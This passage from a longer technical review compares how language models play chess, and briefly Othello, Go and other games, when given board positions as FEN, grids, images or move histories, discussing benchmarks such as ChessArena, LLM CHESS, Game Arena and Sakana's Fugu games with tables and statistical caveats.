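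Adding the move list raised GPT-4.1's rating by 63 points when the model also had the board and by 462 points when it didn't. For Doubao, the gains were 87 and 411 points. The list probably helps more without the board because it supplies information that the board would have provided.

GPT-4.1's two ratings are nearly the same, but each has a rating deviation of 50, so the real difference could be 100 points in either direction. Results on single positions suggest that the board still mattered. With the list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 found a top move 25.9% of the time from the board and 20.1% from the move history. The gaps were larger for o3 (58.7% and 46.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (32.7% and 22.7%). The list nearly removes the difference in legality, but it doesn't show which legal moves are good.

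GPT-4.1 and Doubao drew by fivefold repetition more often in blindfold games with a move list than in games with the board, although the full move history should make repetition easier to avoid. GPT-4.1 did so in 18 of 60 blindfold games and 16 of 182 games with the board, and Doubao in 8 of 24 and none of 60. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, with none of 24 and 15 of 174, though so few blindfold games could miss the effect by chance. A model has to reconstruct earlier positions to detect a repetition, and repeated moves in the conversation may make further repetition more likely.

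A list of legal moves can also lead a model to reason less. In one example, Qwen3-235B answered at once when given the list, but compared five candidate moves without it. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of ChessArena's puzzles from a FEN alone and 7.2% with the list added, while o3's score fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 55.6%. Other models depend on access to legal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), removing the option to look them up cut Grok 3 Mini's performance by almost 30%.

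Newer models still make some illegal moves when they have a list. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave models 559 Lichess puzzles as a FEN with every legal move:

| Model | Illegal | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.2% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.6% | 8.5% |
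| GPT-4o Mini | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 9.0% | 31.9% |

Muse Spark solved more than five times as many puzzles as GPT-4o Mini but made eight times as many illegal moves. Lesort and colleagues suggest that bad formatting causes some of these illegal moves. When the prompt lists the legal moves, the illegal-move rate measures how well a model follows instructions more than how well it knows the board.

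### A board together with the moves

A model can also receive both inputs. ChessArena tested this with GPT-4.1, adding the move history to the FEN in two notations:

| Input to GPT-4.1 | Legal, no list | Top move, no list | Legal, with list | Top move, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEN only | 68.4% | 28.4% | 98.2% | 25.0% |
| FEN and moves in UCI | 70.2% | 26.2% | 97.2% | 29.0% |
| FEN and PGN | 75.4% | 34.5% | 97.0% | 28.7% |

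Adding the history changed most results by only 1 to 5 points, and the researchers conclude that it makes no significant difference. But without a list, the PGN raised the legal-move rate by 7 points and the top-move rate by 6. If the test used the same 1,000 positions, chance is unlikely to explain either gain. The UCI version contains the same kind of information but had no clear effect, so the notation seems to matter more than the history itself. The researchers suggest that PGN is closer to the model's training text.

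Together with the blindfold result, these figures show that the move history helped GPT-4.1 make legal moves, while the board helped it choose better ones. With only the UCI conversation, it made legal moves 72.7% of the time and found a top move 20.2% of the time. With only a FEN, it made slightly fewer legal moves but clearly better ones, and it did best on both measures with a FEN and a PGN.

### What else changed with the input

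The blindfold condition may understate how well models play from move histories, because PGN helped GPT-4.1 and UCI moves didn't. Besides removing the board, the condition spread the moves over separate messages and wrote them in UCI. The 2024 fine-tuning study had already found that gpt-3.5-turbo made more illegal moves when its prompts split a game into messages. ChessArena has no condition with an unbroken PGN and no board, the form in which earlier models played best, so its test compares a FEN with one rather unfavourable way of presenting the moves.

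The quality of the moves in the history may also have hurt performance. The moves come from games between language models, many of them weak, and appear in the conversation as the tested model's own play. Carlini found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved half as many puzzles after an absurd history as after a real one. These games are less extreme, but a history full of poor moves could still make the next move worse, even if the model tracked the position perfectly.

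Reasoning models were also at a disadvantage because the conversation kept their moves but not their reasoning, so on every turn they had to rebuild the board from the first ply within one answer. A person playing blindfold remembers the position and updates it after each ply. A model allowed to keep notes could do the same, and would need only a few hundred tokens per update.

The newer Chinese chess test in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) is closer to that arrangement. In its blindfold condition, the model gets no board, FEN or legal-move list, but it receives a short description of what changed after each move. It can also record private reasoning without ending its turn. Three illegal moves in one turn lose the game. The descriptions make the board easier to update than bare moves would, so performance depends less on decoding notation and more on tracking the board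 correctly over many turns.

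## FEN, drawn boards, images and added move history

Nearly all the board positions in the tests so far were written in FEN, but the same position can also be given as a grid of characters, a list of pieces or an image. If a model does much better with one format than another, a poor result with FEN may be due to the notation rather than the position itself, and "giving the model the board" covers several experimental conditions.

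### Three text boards against a random player

*LLM CHESS* compared text formats for the board in full games by two reasoning models from 2025, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort. They played Black against a program that chose legal moves at random. Each turn began a new conversation with no record of the game, and the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves or make a move. The default board used Unicode chess symbols, and other versions used a grid of letters and dots (ASCII) or a FEN. Each model played 30 games per setting. A win scored 100, a draw 50 and a loss 0.

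| Setting | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode board (default) | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| ASCII board | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| FEN | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| FEN, no legal-move list available | 86.7 | 36.7 |
| Unicode board, earlier moves added | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Unicode board and legal moves already in the prompt | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| The same, earlier moves added | 95.0 | 66.7 |

Thirty games leave a good deal of room for chance. If o4-mini lost no games with the default board, its 73.3 means 14 wins and 16 draws. Losses were rare in longer runs of that setting, where the published percentages work out to one loss in 74 games for o4-mini and one in 52 for Grok 3 Mini. For a model that wins a share w of n games and draws the rest, the standard error of the score, in points, is

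$$50\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

This comes to about 4.6 points for 14 wins in 30 games. The difference between two settings usually has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, so chance can easily produce a gap of less than 10 points.

By that standard, o4-mini did better with FEN than with the Unicode board, scoring 22 points higher. Its 15-point gain with the ASCII board over Unicode is probably real too, but the 7-point difference between ASCII and FEN could be chance. Grok 3 Mini scored about the same with all three. The longer runs gave default scores of 70.9 and 58.7, so the Unicode results weren't due to bad luck in 30 games.

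Even so, o4-mini could use a Unicode board. When the prompt contained that board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7, as high as with FEN. With only the legal moves in the prompt it scored 93.3, and with only the board 83.3. FEN's advantage therefore appeared when the model had to request its information, and may come more from how the model handled those requests than from how it read the symbols. The formats also overlapped slightly, because in every setting the error message for an illegal move contained the FEN.

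These scores are a poor measure of how often the models broke the rules. In the longer runs, neither model forfeited a game over illegal or unusable answers. Grok 3 Mini drew 63.5% of its games by reaching the 100-move limit. FEN improved o4-mini's ability to checkmate a very weak opponent before the game ended in a draw.

### Removing the legal moves and adding the earlier ones

The setting without a legal-move list is more informative about legality. A Unicode board doesn't show castling or en passant rights, so the researchers replaced it with a FEN when they removed the list. Without the list, o4-mini scored 86.7. This should be compared with its FEN score of 95.0 rather than its default score of 73.3, because the default used a Unicode board. The drop of 8 points is small enough to be chance.

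Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3 to 36.7 on the same comparison, a drop too large to be chance. A score of 36.7 means it lost eight more games than it won. A random player hardly ever delivers checkmate, so most of its losses must have been forfeits for failing to produce a legal move. It couldn't work out legal moves reliably even though it always had the complete position, in the format with the most information.

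Adding the earlier moves, in UCI notation, raised Grok 3 Mini's score by 13 points over the default, or 16 over the longer run. For o4-mini the gain was only 3 points. Both models made far fewer blunders, which *LLM CHESS* defines as moves that cut a player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points:

| Model | Blunders without earlier moves | Blunders with earlier moves |
|---|---|---|
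| o4-mini | 11.2% of moves | 1.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 9.1% of moves | 3.5% |

o4-mini's score barely changed, possibly because the score counts only how a game ends, and a model can stop blundering and still not win.

Adding move history to the FEN may have helped the models carry on with a plan, such as trapping the enemy king, because each turn otherwise began without context from earlier ones. Ruoss and colleagues' FEN-only model had a similar problem when it switched between winning plans. The usual argument for adding history, that it shows repetitions, can't explain these results because neither model drew a game by repetition in the longer runs without history.

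The benefit disappeared once the prompt contained the board and the legal moves. Both models then scored slightly lower with the earlier moves than without them, but the differences could be due to chance. With GPT-4.1, adding UCI moves to a FEN also had no clear effect, while adding a PGN helped. Adding earlier moves therefore helps less reliably than Grok 3 Mini's 13-point gain suggests.

### Finding squares in a FEN and in a grid

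FEN is compact because it replaces runs of empty squares with digits, but this also makes the distance between two squares in the text unpredictable. In the Ruy Lopez FEN, the black rook on a8 and the pawn on a7 are nine characters apart, while the pawns on e5 and e4 are four characters apart:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R
```

Both pairs are vertical neighbours on the board. To find what is directly below a piece, a model has to count squares from the start of one rank, then count again in the next. FEN also lists the ranks from 8 down to 1, so the sixth group of characters describes rank 3.

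In the grid of letters and dots shown earlier, the square directly below any given square is always 16 characters later, counting spaces and the line break, and the next square down a diagonal is always 14 or 18 characters later. A model can learn these fixed distances once and use them for every rook, bishop and queen. However, the grid is longer than FEN and leaves out FEN's other fields.

Tokenization can undo part of this regularity. If a tokenizer turns "pppp" into one token, the model has to learn that this token covers four squares. Junkin and Nathanson's pretrained models failed to learn from FEN until each character was its own token. That result doesn't show how much tokenization hurts a general chat model, which has seen many FEN lines in training and may have learned to handle them. Spaces between the symbols of a grid help keep them in separate tokens. Unicode chess symbols take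 three bytes each in UTF-8, so a tokenizer may split one symbol into several tokens.

A list of pieces, such as "Knight f3, b1", gives each knight's square directly, so a model doesn't have to count. But to tell that d7 is empty, the model has to check the squares of all the pieces on both sides. Grids and FEN lines are organised by square, so they suit that question better.

### The same position in FEN and in prose

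Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether models evaluate a position the same way in FEN and in prose. They took 500 positions from Lichess games, after 8 to 20 plies, and used a template to turn each FEN into an English list of pieces and squares, with the castling rights and the other fields. In late 2025, they had six models estimate White's advantage in centipawns from both versions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before it answered.

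The table gives the average gap between the two estimates. It also gives the share of all 500 pairs in which the model answered both times and its two estimates were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a knight. The last two columns give the same share for boards that the researchers flipped left to right or rotated 180 degrees.

| Model | Average gap, FEN and prose | Within 300, FEN and prose | Within 300, flipped board | Within 300, rotated board |
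|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 94.4% | 65.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 121 | 93.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 36 | 88.2% | 71.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 59.8% | 27.2% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 476 | 54.2% | 42.8% | 10.6% |

Four of the models gave much the same evaluation from prose as from FEN. Kimi K2 Turbo's share is lower than its average gap would suggest because 59 pairs lacked an answer. All 441 pairs it answered were within the 300-centipawn limit. Grok 4.1 Fast's evaluations differed by more than that in 124 pairs, and it left 105 pairs incomplete.

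The test is lenient because most games are still fairly level after 8 to 20 plies. A model that answered "about equal" to everything would score almost perfect agreement. The averages also leave out pairs in which a model reported a forced checkmate. Each model was given each version only once, so part of the gap may be variation that would also appear if it were given the same FEN twice. Agreement also doesn't show which format leads to better evaluations, since Hu and colleagues measured accuracy against Stockfish only for the FEN versions.

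### Boards that look upside down

The rotation test exposes a much larger weakness in reading FEN. Hu and colleagues used positions without pawns, where turning the board by 180 degrees does not change who is winning. A piece on a1, for example, moves to h8 and keeps its colour. No model gave matching evaluations for more than 10.6% of the pairs of original and rotated positions.

The models often failed to recognise the rotated positions as legal. Six models were each asked to evaluate 500 positions, and they gave no evaluation in 1,367 of the 3,000 cases, compared with 355 for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 answers, the model described the position as illegal or impossible, and in 818 it said one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

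Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, flagged white kings on d1 and e1 as a problem. Rotation moves a black king from e8 to d1. The model may have misidentified that king as White's because of its square, then added another on e1 because White's king normally starts there. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that models may rely on the order of an ordinary FEN, which starts with Black's home ranks and ends with White's. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, White's king was on the seventh or eighth rank.

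Flipping the board from left to right keeps every rank in place, and the models performed far better on flipped boards than on rotated ones. But the two sets of positions also differ in other ways. The rotated boards came from random games with the pawns removed, and in 223 pairs the original had castling rights that the rotated version lacked. Unusual positions could account for some of the failures, but not for the near quadrupling of empty answers when the same positions were rotated.

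These models therefore read a FEN best when it looks like the positions in their training text, much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played best when the move history looked like a normal game. Ordinary games seldom produce boards as strange as the rotated ones, so the effect on normal play is probably much smaller.

The models also made the opposite error. Hu and colleagues showed them 500 illegal positions, with faults such as two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. DeepSeek Chat gave a numerical evaluation for 279 of them, Grok 4.1 Fast for 222, GPT-5.1 for 50 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 20.

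### Misreading a board and misapplying the rules

A model given a FEN may make an illegal move because it misreads the board or because it misapplies the rules. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) provides evidence of both. The benchmark has 3,500 questions in 50 tasks, from listing the pieces to choosing the best comment on a move. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, sometimes misplaced a knight or invented a piece, even with reasoning turned on. In other cases it reasoned wrongly about which moves were legal, or analysed a position correctly and then gave the wrong move.

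To see how much misreading matters, Wen and colleagues added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the prompts. This told the models nothing that the FEN didn't already contain:

| Model | FEN | FEN and piece list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 31.0% |

The figures are shares of correct answers over the whole benchmark. One task is to produce exactly such a list, so a model could copy the answer from the prompt. That task makes up 100 of the 3,500 questions, so copying could add at most about 3 points. The rest of the gain, at least 6 points for Claude and 4 for Gemini, must come from other tasks. This suggests that both models had missed some answers because they had trouble reading the FEN. Most answers were still wrong with the list, so that trouble explains only some of the errors.

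Some models have little trouble reading the position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could name the pieces in *ChessArena*'s single-square test but often failed to find legal moves, so a piece list would do little to help it.

*ChessQA* also includes three tasks that combine a board position with a list of moves. The model receives a FEN and the moves that follow it in UCI notation, and has to write the resulting FEN. The tasks use 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15 moves. The positions come from at least 30 plies into real games, and the answer must match the correct FEN in every field.

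GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% over the 11 basic tasks, which include these three and have 100 questions each. Even if all its errors were in these three tasks, it got about 89% of their 300 questions right. DeepSeek-R1 nearly always failed to reconstruct positions in *ChessArena*, but it is an older model and the move histories it was given were several times as long. GPT-5's result shows that a strong reasoning model from 2025 could keep a board up to date over a short run of moves. A prompt could therefore give an occasional FEN followed by the moves since then, so that the model doesn't have to replay the whole game.

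### Pictures of the board

An image of the board places neighbouring squares next to each other in every direction and shows empty squares directly, where FEN uses digits to count them. But a model has to recognise the pieces by their shape, and the image, like any other drawn board, leaves out the side to move and the castling and en passant rights. *ChessQA* cites two earlier benchmarks, SEAM and IsoBench, which gave models the same positions as FEN and as images and found that performance differed between the two.

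*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compares images and FEN on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The paper is mainly about image generators that mark a move on a picture of the board, but it also tests Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images. Without chess training, the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions did worse than a program playing random legal moves, whether they received a picture or a FEN. The random program found the right move 5.5% of the time, and the larger Qwen model found it 0.8% of the time. Many of the larger model's answers were probably illegal or unreadable, because a model that usually made legal moves would be unlikely to score that far below random play.

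Training removed most of the difference between picture and text. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-VL on images of one million puzzles and a text-only model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, on the same puzzles in FEN. Both answered in UCI notation, without reasoning first:

| Test | Images (Qwen3-VL-8B) | FEN (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| Puzzles unlike those in training | 34.1% | 32.7% |
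| Change when the board is flipped from left to right | -5.5 points | -7.1 points |
| Kept the old move after a changed piece made another move best | 61.1% | 65.6% |

The image model did slightly better on every line, but the overall gap of 1.1 points could be due to chance, and the two models differ in more than their input. Increasing the training data to three million puzzles had a much larger effect, raising the FEN model's score from 40.9% to 52.0%.

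As the last line of the table shows, when Razlighi and colleagues changed one piece so that a different move became best, both models usually still chose the original move. They may have overlooked the changed piece, or seen it and failed to work out what it meant. A puzzle score can't distinguish between these errors, or between a legal but bad move and an illegal one. Making these distinctions for images would require a version of *ChessArena*'s single-square test.

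Experiments with an image classifier suggest that, at least after training, recognizing the board isn't the main obstacle to solving chess puzzles from images. Razlighi and colleagues fed the output of DINOv2, a general image-recognition network, into a small transformer that picked one of 4,096 move labels. It solved 50.0% of the puzzles. Image networks cut a picture into patches, much as a tokenizer cuts up text, and when the patches didn't line up with the squares, the score dropped only to 48.1%. Changing the output had a far bigger effect. The network solved 78.5% when it scored each move from its features for the starting and ending squares, instead of choosing from a list of unrelated labels.

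The image generators also show that a picture of the board can be enough for mostly legal play. They receive no rules or list of legal moves, and they answer by tinting the starting square blue and the ending square red, so they can mark illegal moves. One such generator marked a legal move in about 88% of test positions after training on one million puzzles, and in 97.0% after three million.

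## Full games by 2026 models, with and without a board

By early 2026, the strongest language models rarely broke the rules in full games when they received both the board position and the move history. The best evidence comes from Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform where language models play against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a chess tournament among eleven models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, for a total of 2,200.

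On each turn, the prompt gives the model a FEN, the moves so far in PGN and the colour it is playing. It tells the model to reason step by step and play its strongest move in SAN, but doesn't list the legal moves. If the answer is illegal or unreadable, the software replies only that the move wasn't legal and asks for another. The model can retry three times and loses the game if the fourth attempt also fails.

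One published prompt comes from a late endgame with Black to move:

```
8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54
```

Only the two kings, a black rook and a black pawn are left, and the rook can give checkmate by moving to h5. The prompt also contains the 107 plies that led to this position. Given only those moves, a model would have to work out which pieces were left before it could look for the checkmate.

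Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included both FEN and the move history because some models, especially those available when the platform launched, struggled to read FEN but handled move text well. They give no figures for this, but it matches the trouble earlier chat models had with FEN. They also thought the history might help a model adapt to its opponent. Because every model received both inputs, the tournament doesn't show how much either helped.

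### Retries in Game Arena

The average number of retries per game varied widely between models:

| Model | Game Arena rating | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Under 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | Usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | More than 5, often more than 10 |
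| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

The rating scale sets the weakest model to zero, so these ratings aren't comparable with human ratings. Models retry after badly formatted answers as well as illegal moves. If a model has 40 turns in a game, 0.2 retries means about 0.5% of its answers failed, and ten retries means 20%.

Retries keep most of these failures from deciding games. Suppose 20% of a model's answers fail, independently of each other. The model would fail at least once in almost every 40-turn game, but it would fail four times in a row on the same turn in only about 6% of them. Real failures are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a position once may misread it again. Even so, the retry count is a much better measure of legality than the rating is.

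In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think the models have memorised standard openings and become confused as positions get more complex. A common error was leaving the king in check. The models had the current FEN throughout, so the late errors can't be due only to a missing board. However, a model that relied on the move text would still have had more to track as the game went on.

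Most games opened with the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament starting from 20 popular two-ply openings. The ranking was almost the same, and the retries again came mostly in the middle and late game.

### Four blindfold games

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes full games without a board. Fugu, which Sakana AI released in June 2026, is a language model that directs other models. For each request, it picks one model from a pool that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that model answers. Fugu played one game against each of those three and one against Stockfish limited to about 2100 Elo. Sakana AI calls the three language models A, B and C without revealing which is which.

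The first message contains the player's colour, an opening as a numbered list of UCI moves, and a request for a move. Every later message contains only the opponent's reply, such as c1e3. The players never receive a board, a FEN or a legal-move list. Each game takes place in a single session, which would normally keep the earlier moves in the conversation, although Sakana AI describes the setup as playing from memory. The input is therefore close to the blindfold mode in *ChessArena*, which also spread UCI moves over separate messages.

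Fugu won all four games by checkmate:

| Opponent | Fugu's colour | Length in moves | Opening plies supplied | Moves Fugu chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Black | 33 | 11 | 28 |
| Model B | Black | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Model C | Black | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| Stockfish at about 2100 | White | 28 | 16 | 20 |

Fugu's average centipawn loss was about 18 to 30 per game, compared with about 46 to 72 for its opponents. By Stockfish's standard labels, it made no mistakes or blunders, while every opponent made at least one. Stockfish searched only eight plies deep, so it may have missed some errors.

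The game against Stockfish ended with a combination that would be hard to find without an accurate board. Fugu gave up a rook on h8, brought its queen to the open h-file with check and delivered checkmate on h7:

```
26. Rh8+ Kxh8 27. Qh2+ Kg8 28. Qh7#
```

This works because a white pawn on g6 protects the queen on h7 and covers f7, while Black's rook on f8 blocks the king's other way out. Fugu moved that pawn to g6 only two turns before the sacrifice, but the rook had been on f8 since Black castled on move 9.

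A model can play a legal move based on a wrong picture of the board, and Model A may have done so in its game against Fugu. On move 18, it moved its queen to d3, attacking Black's bishop on a3. Fugu moved the bishop to c5. Model A then moved its queen to a3, where the bishop captured it without loss. The queen would have captured the bishop if it had still been on a3, so Model A may have missed Fugu's last move. It could also have made an ordinary blunder, and the game record doesn't show which. Counting illegal moves would not catch the error in either case.

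Sakana AI chose these four games as illustrations and says they don't represent a win rate. Because they were selected, they also give limited evidence about how often Fugu makes illegal moves. All 82 of Fugu's moves in the published records are legal, but the company gives no rule for illegal answers and no count of them. A player that made illegal moves 1% of the time would still have a 44% chance of playing 82 legal moves in a row, and a developer choosing examples would be unlikely to pick a game that ended in a forfeit.

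The games were also short, lasting 50 to 66 plies, about half the average length at which o3 failed in *ChessArena*'s blindfold positions. Fugu can also use a different model on every turn, so its wins don't show how well any one model tracks a board. Sakana AI didn't repeat the games with a board, so it is unknown whether Fugu or its opponents would have played better with one.

### A reported rise from 8% to 73%

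In a much-quoted claim, *ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark summary dated July 2026, reports that giving "Claude Opus" a list of legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The benchmark is unrelated to the training dataset of the same name built by Ruoss and colleagues. According to the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary after a long argument in which the blogger pressed it to accept that language models play chess badly.

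The claim is weak evidence because the summary doesn't give the version of Opus, the number of positions or the full prompt, so it's unclear whether the model had a board. Both percentages are also strangely low compared with *ChessArena*'s results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Unreadable answers could explain a rate of 8%, but so could an old version of Opus or an unusual prompt.

The summary's own evidence also doesn't support its conclusion, which describes the list as "externally supplying the board state". The list also applies the rules for the model, as stated earlier in the summary.

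Its other figures are more informative. ChessBench's coherence score multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without any illegal move. A score of 0.915 therefore means that at most 8.5% of games contained an illegal move. If a model has 40 turns per game and its errors are independent, a legal rate of m gives a coherence of

$$m \times m^{40} = m^{41}$$

This makes it possible to estimate the illegal-move rate behind each score:

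| Model | Coherence | Games with an illegal move | Estimated illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | At most 8.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | At most 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.810 | At most 19.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | At most 23.6% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 0.716 | At most 28.4% | 0.8% |

By this estimate, all five models made fewer than one illegal move in 100. A low coherence score mostly reflects small error rates adding up over a game. The summary calls Gemini 3.1 Pro the best model because of its rating of 1149, then says that "the best model" loses up to 8.5% of games to illegal moves, but that figure is for GPT-5.4.

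### Puzzles that don't count illegal moves

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models only the FEN of each position. Its 100 computer-generated positions each have one best move according to Stockfish. They come from simulated games that start with six random moves by each side, so they don't follow familiar openings. The model may write up to a million tokens before it submits one move in UCI notation, and it gets no second attempt.

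An answer counts as correct only if it matches the best move. An illegal move, a missing answer and a sound second-best move all score zero, so the benchmark can't measure how often models play legal moves. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, the highest score by a leading model was below 40%.

You can tell little from a puzzle score about how often a player breaks the rules. Epoch AI gave five people 20 chess puzzles each. The two top players solved 75%, and a player with a United States rating of 2265 solved only half. Someone that strong knows the rules and can see the board, so the errors were almost certainly legal moves that weren't the best.

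An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their tokens in the first version without submitting a move. The second version, released that month, prompts the model to continue if its answer is cut off and requires an immediate move if the whole token budget runs out. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't exactly comparable, even though both give the model the same kind of input for each position.

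### Why the scores can't be subtracted

It might seem possible to find the effect of the board by subtracting a blindfold score from a score with a board. But these tests differ in much more than the input:

| Test | What the model receives | After an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | FEN and all moves in PGN | Up to three retries, then a loss |
| Fugu's blindfold games | Opening in UCI notation, then the opponent's replies | No published rule |
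| ChessBench | Not stated in the summary | The game no longer counts as clean |
| Epoch AI's puzzles | FEN | The puzzle counts as wrong |

Gemini 3 Pro needed up to one retry in every five games with the board in its prompt, while Fugu's published blindfold games contain no illegal moves. This difference could come from the models, the choice of games or illegal answers left out of the record, so it doesn't show that removing the board makes play more legal.

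Results for o3 vary greatly even between tests that include a board. Its failure rate in *ChessArena* was 2% on single positions and over 50% in full games. Its retries in Game Arena imply a rate of about 1% to 4%, again assuming 40 turns per game. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of the board or create a false one.

A direct test would run the blindfold games twice, with the same model, opponents and openings, and add a FEN to each message in one of the runs. It would need far more than four games. If illegal moves made up 0.5% of answers with the board and 1% without it, detecting the difference reliably would take about 4,700 moves, or nearly 120 games of 40 turns, under each condition. Because errors cluster within games, the number would be even higher.

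### How far the problem has shrunk

Comparisons within Game Arena are safer because every model gets the same prompt. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro seven months later. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, compared with about 0.5 to 1.7 for o3. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which also came out after o3, needed many more retries, so newer models aren't always more reliable.

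An earlier Game Arena event, an exhibition tournament between eight models in August 2025, offers a rougher comparison. The models again had no legal-move list. According to Jacobs, in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*, they had up to 60 minutes per move and risked forfeiting for persistent illegal moves. *The Spectator* called the play woeful but noted that most games ended in checkmate instead of disqualification. By early 2026, the best model rarely needed a retry.

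When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued PGN records in 2023, about 0.3% of its answers failed, and many of those gave a result instead of a move. Gemini 3 Pro's figure of under 0.2 retries per game doesn't show that it did better than the older model. The clearer improvement since 2023 is that the best chat and reasoning models now also play games with almost no illegal moves.

There is less evidence of progress without a board. Nearly all of o3's blindfold games in *ChessArena* ended in forfeits, while the three games between Fugu and other language models reached checkmate after 25 to 33 moves. Some 2026 models can therefore finish a game of ordinary length without a board, but four selected games don't show how often they fail.

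## Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Othello and other games

An ordinary chess move changes two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it reaches. A tic-tac-toe move changes only one, while a move in Othello or Go can change a dozen. If giving a model the board position helps mainly because it is hard to track the position from a list of moves, it should make almost no difference in tic-tac-toe and a large difference in Othello or Go.

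### How much each move changes

In tic-tac-toe, players take turns marking cells in a three-by-three grid, and marks never move or disappear. Gomoku works the same way on a 15-by-15 grid, where the goal is five in a row. In either game, an ordered list of moves gives the position almost directly, because turn order shows who made each mark.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and each disc falls to the lowest empty row. If the record gives only the column, the reader has to count the earlier discs in that column to find the row.

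In Go, players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. The move record doesn't list the captured stones, and players can play on the emptied points again, so the same coordinate may appear twice.

| Game | What the record of a move leaves out | Points that change |
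|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Gomoku | Only whose turn it was | 1 |
| Connect Four | The row | 1 |
| Xiangqi (Chinese chess), start and end points | Which piece moved | 2 |
| Chess, UCI notation | Which piece moved, the castling rook, a pawn taken en passant | 2 to 4 |
| Go | Captured stones | 1, plus each captured stone |
| Othello | Flipped discs | 2 or more |

### A nine-move game of Othello

Othello starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5, with row 1 at the top. Black moves first, and this game ends after nine moves:

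```
e6 f4 e3 f6 g5 d6 e7 f5 c5
```

Here are rows 3 to 7 before and after the last move. The other rows are empty.

```
  a b c d e f g h        a b c d e f g h
3 . . . . B . . .      3 . . . . B . . .
4 . . . W B B . .      4 . . . B B B . .
5 . . . W W W B .      5 . . B B B B B .
6 . . . W B B . .      6 . . . B B B . .
7 . . . . B . . .      7 . . . . B . . .
```

Black's disc on c5 traps three white discs along the row, against the black disc on g5. It also traps d4 against e3 on one diagonal and d6 against e7 on the other. All five flip to black, so a two-character move changes six squares and leaves White with no discs.

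The square e5 never appears in the record because it has a disc from the start, but that disc changes colour five times, on moves 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9. In chess, a reader can find what stands on a square by searching back for the last move that names it, but the same search in this Othello game finds nothing for e5.

Errors also spread differently. Suppose a model misses that White's move to f5 turned e5 white. When Black makes the last move, c5, the model still has a black disc at e5, so it flips only d5. Its board is now correct at e5 again, but it has f5 as white when it should be black.

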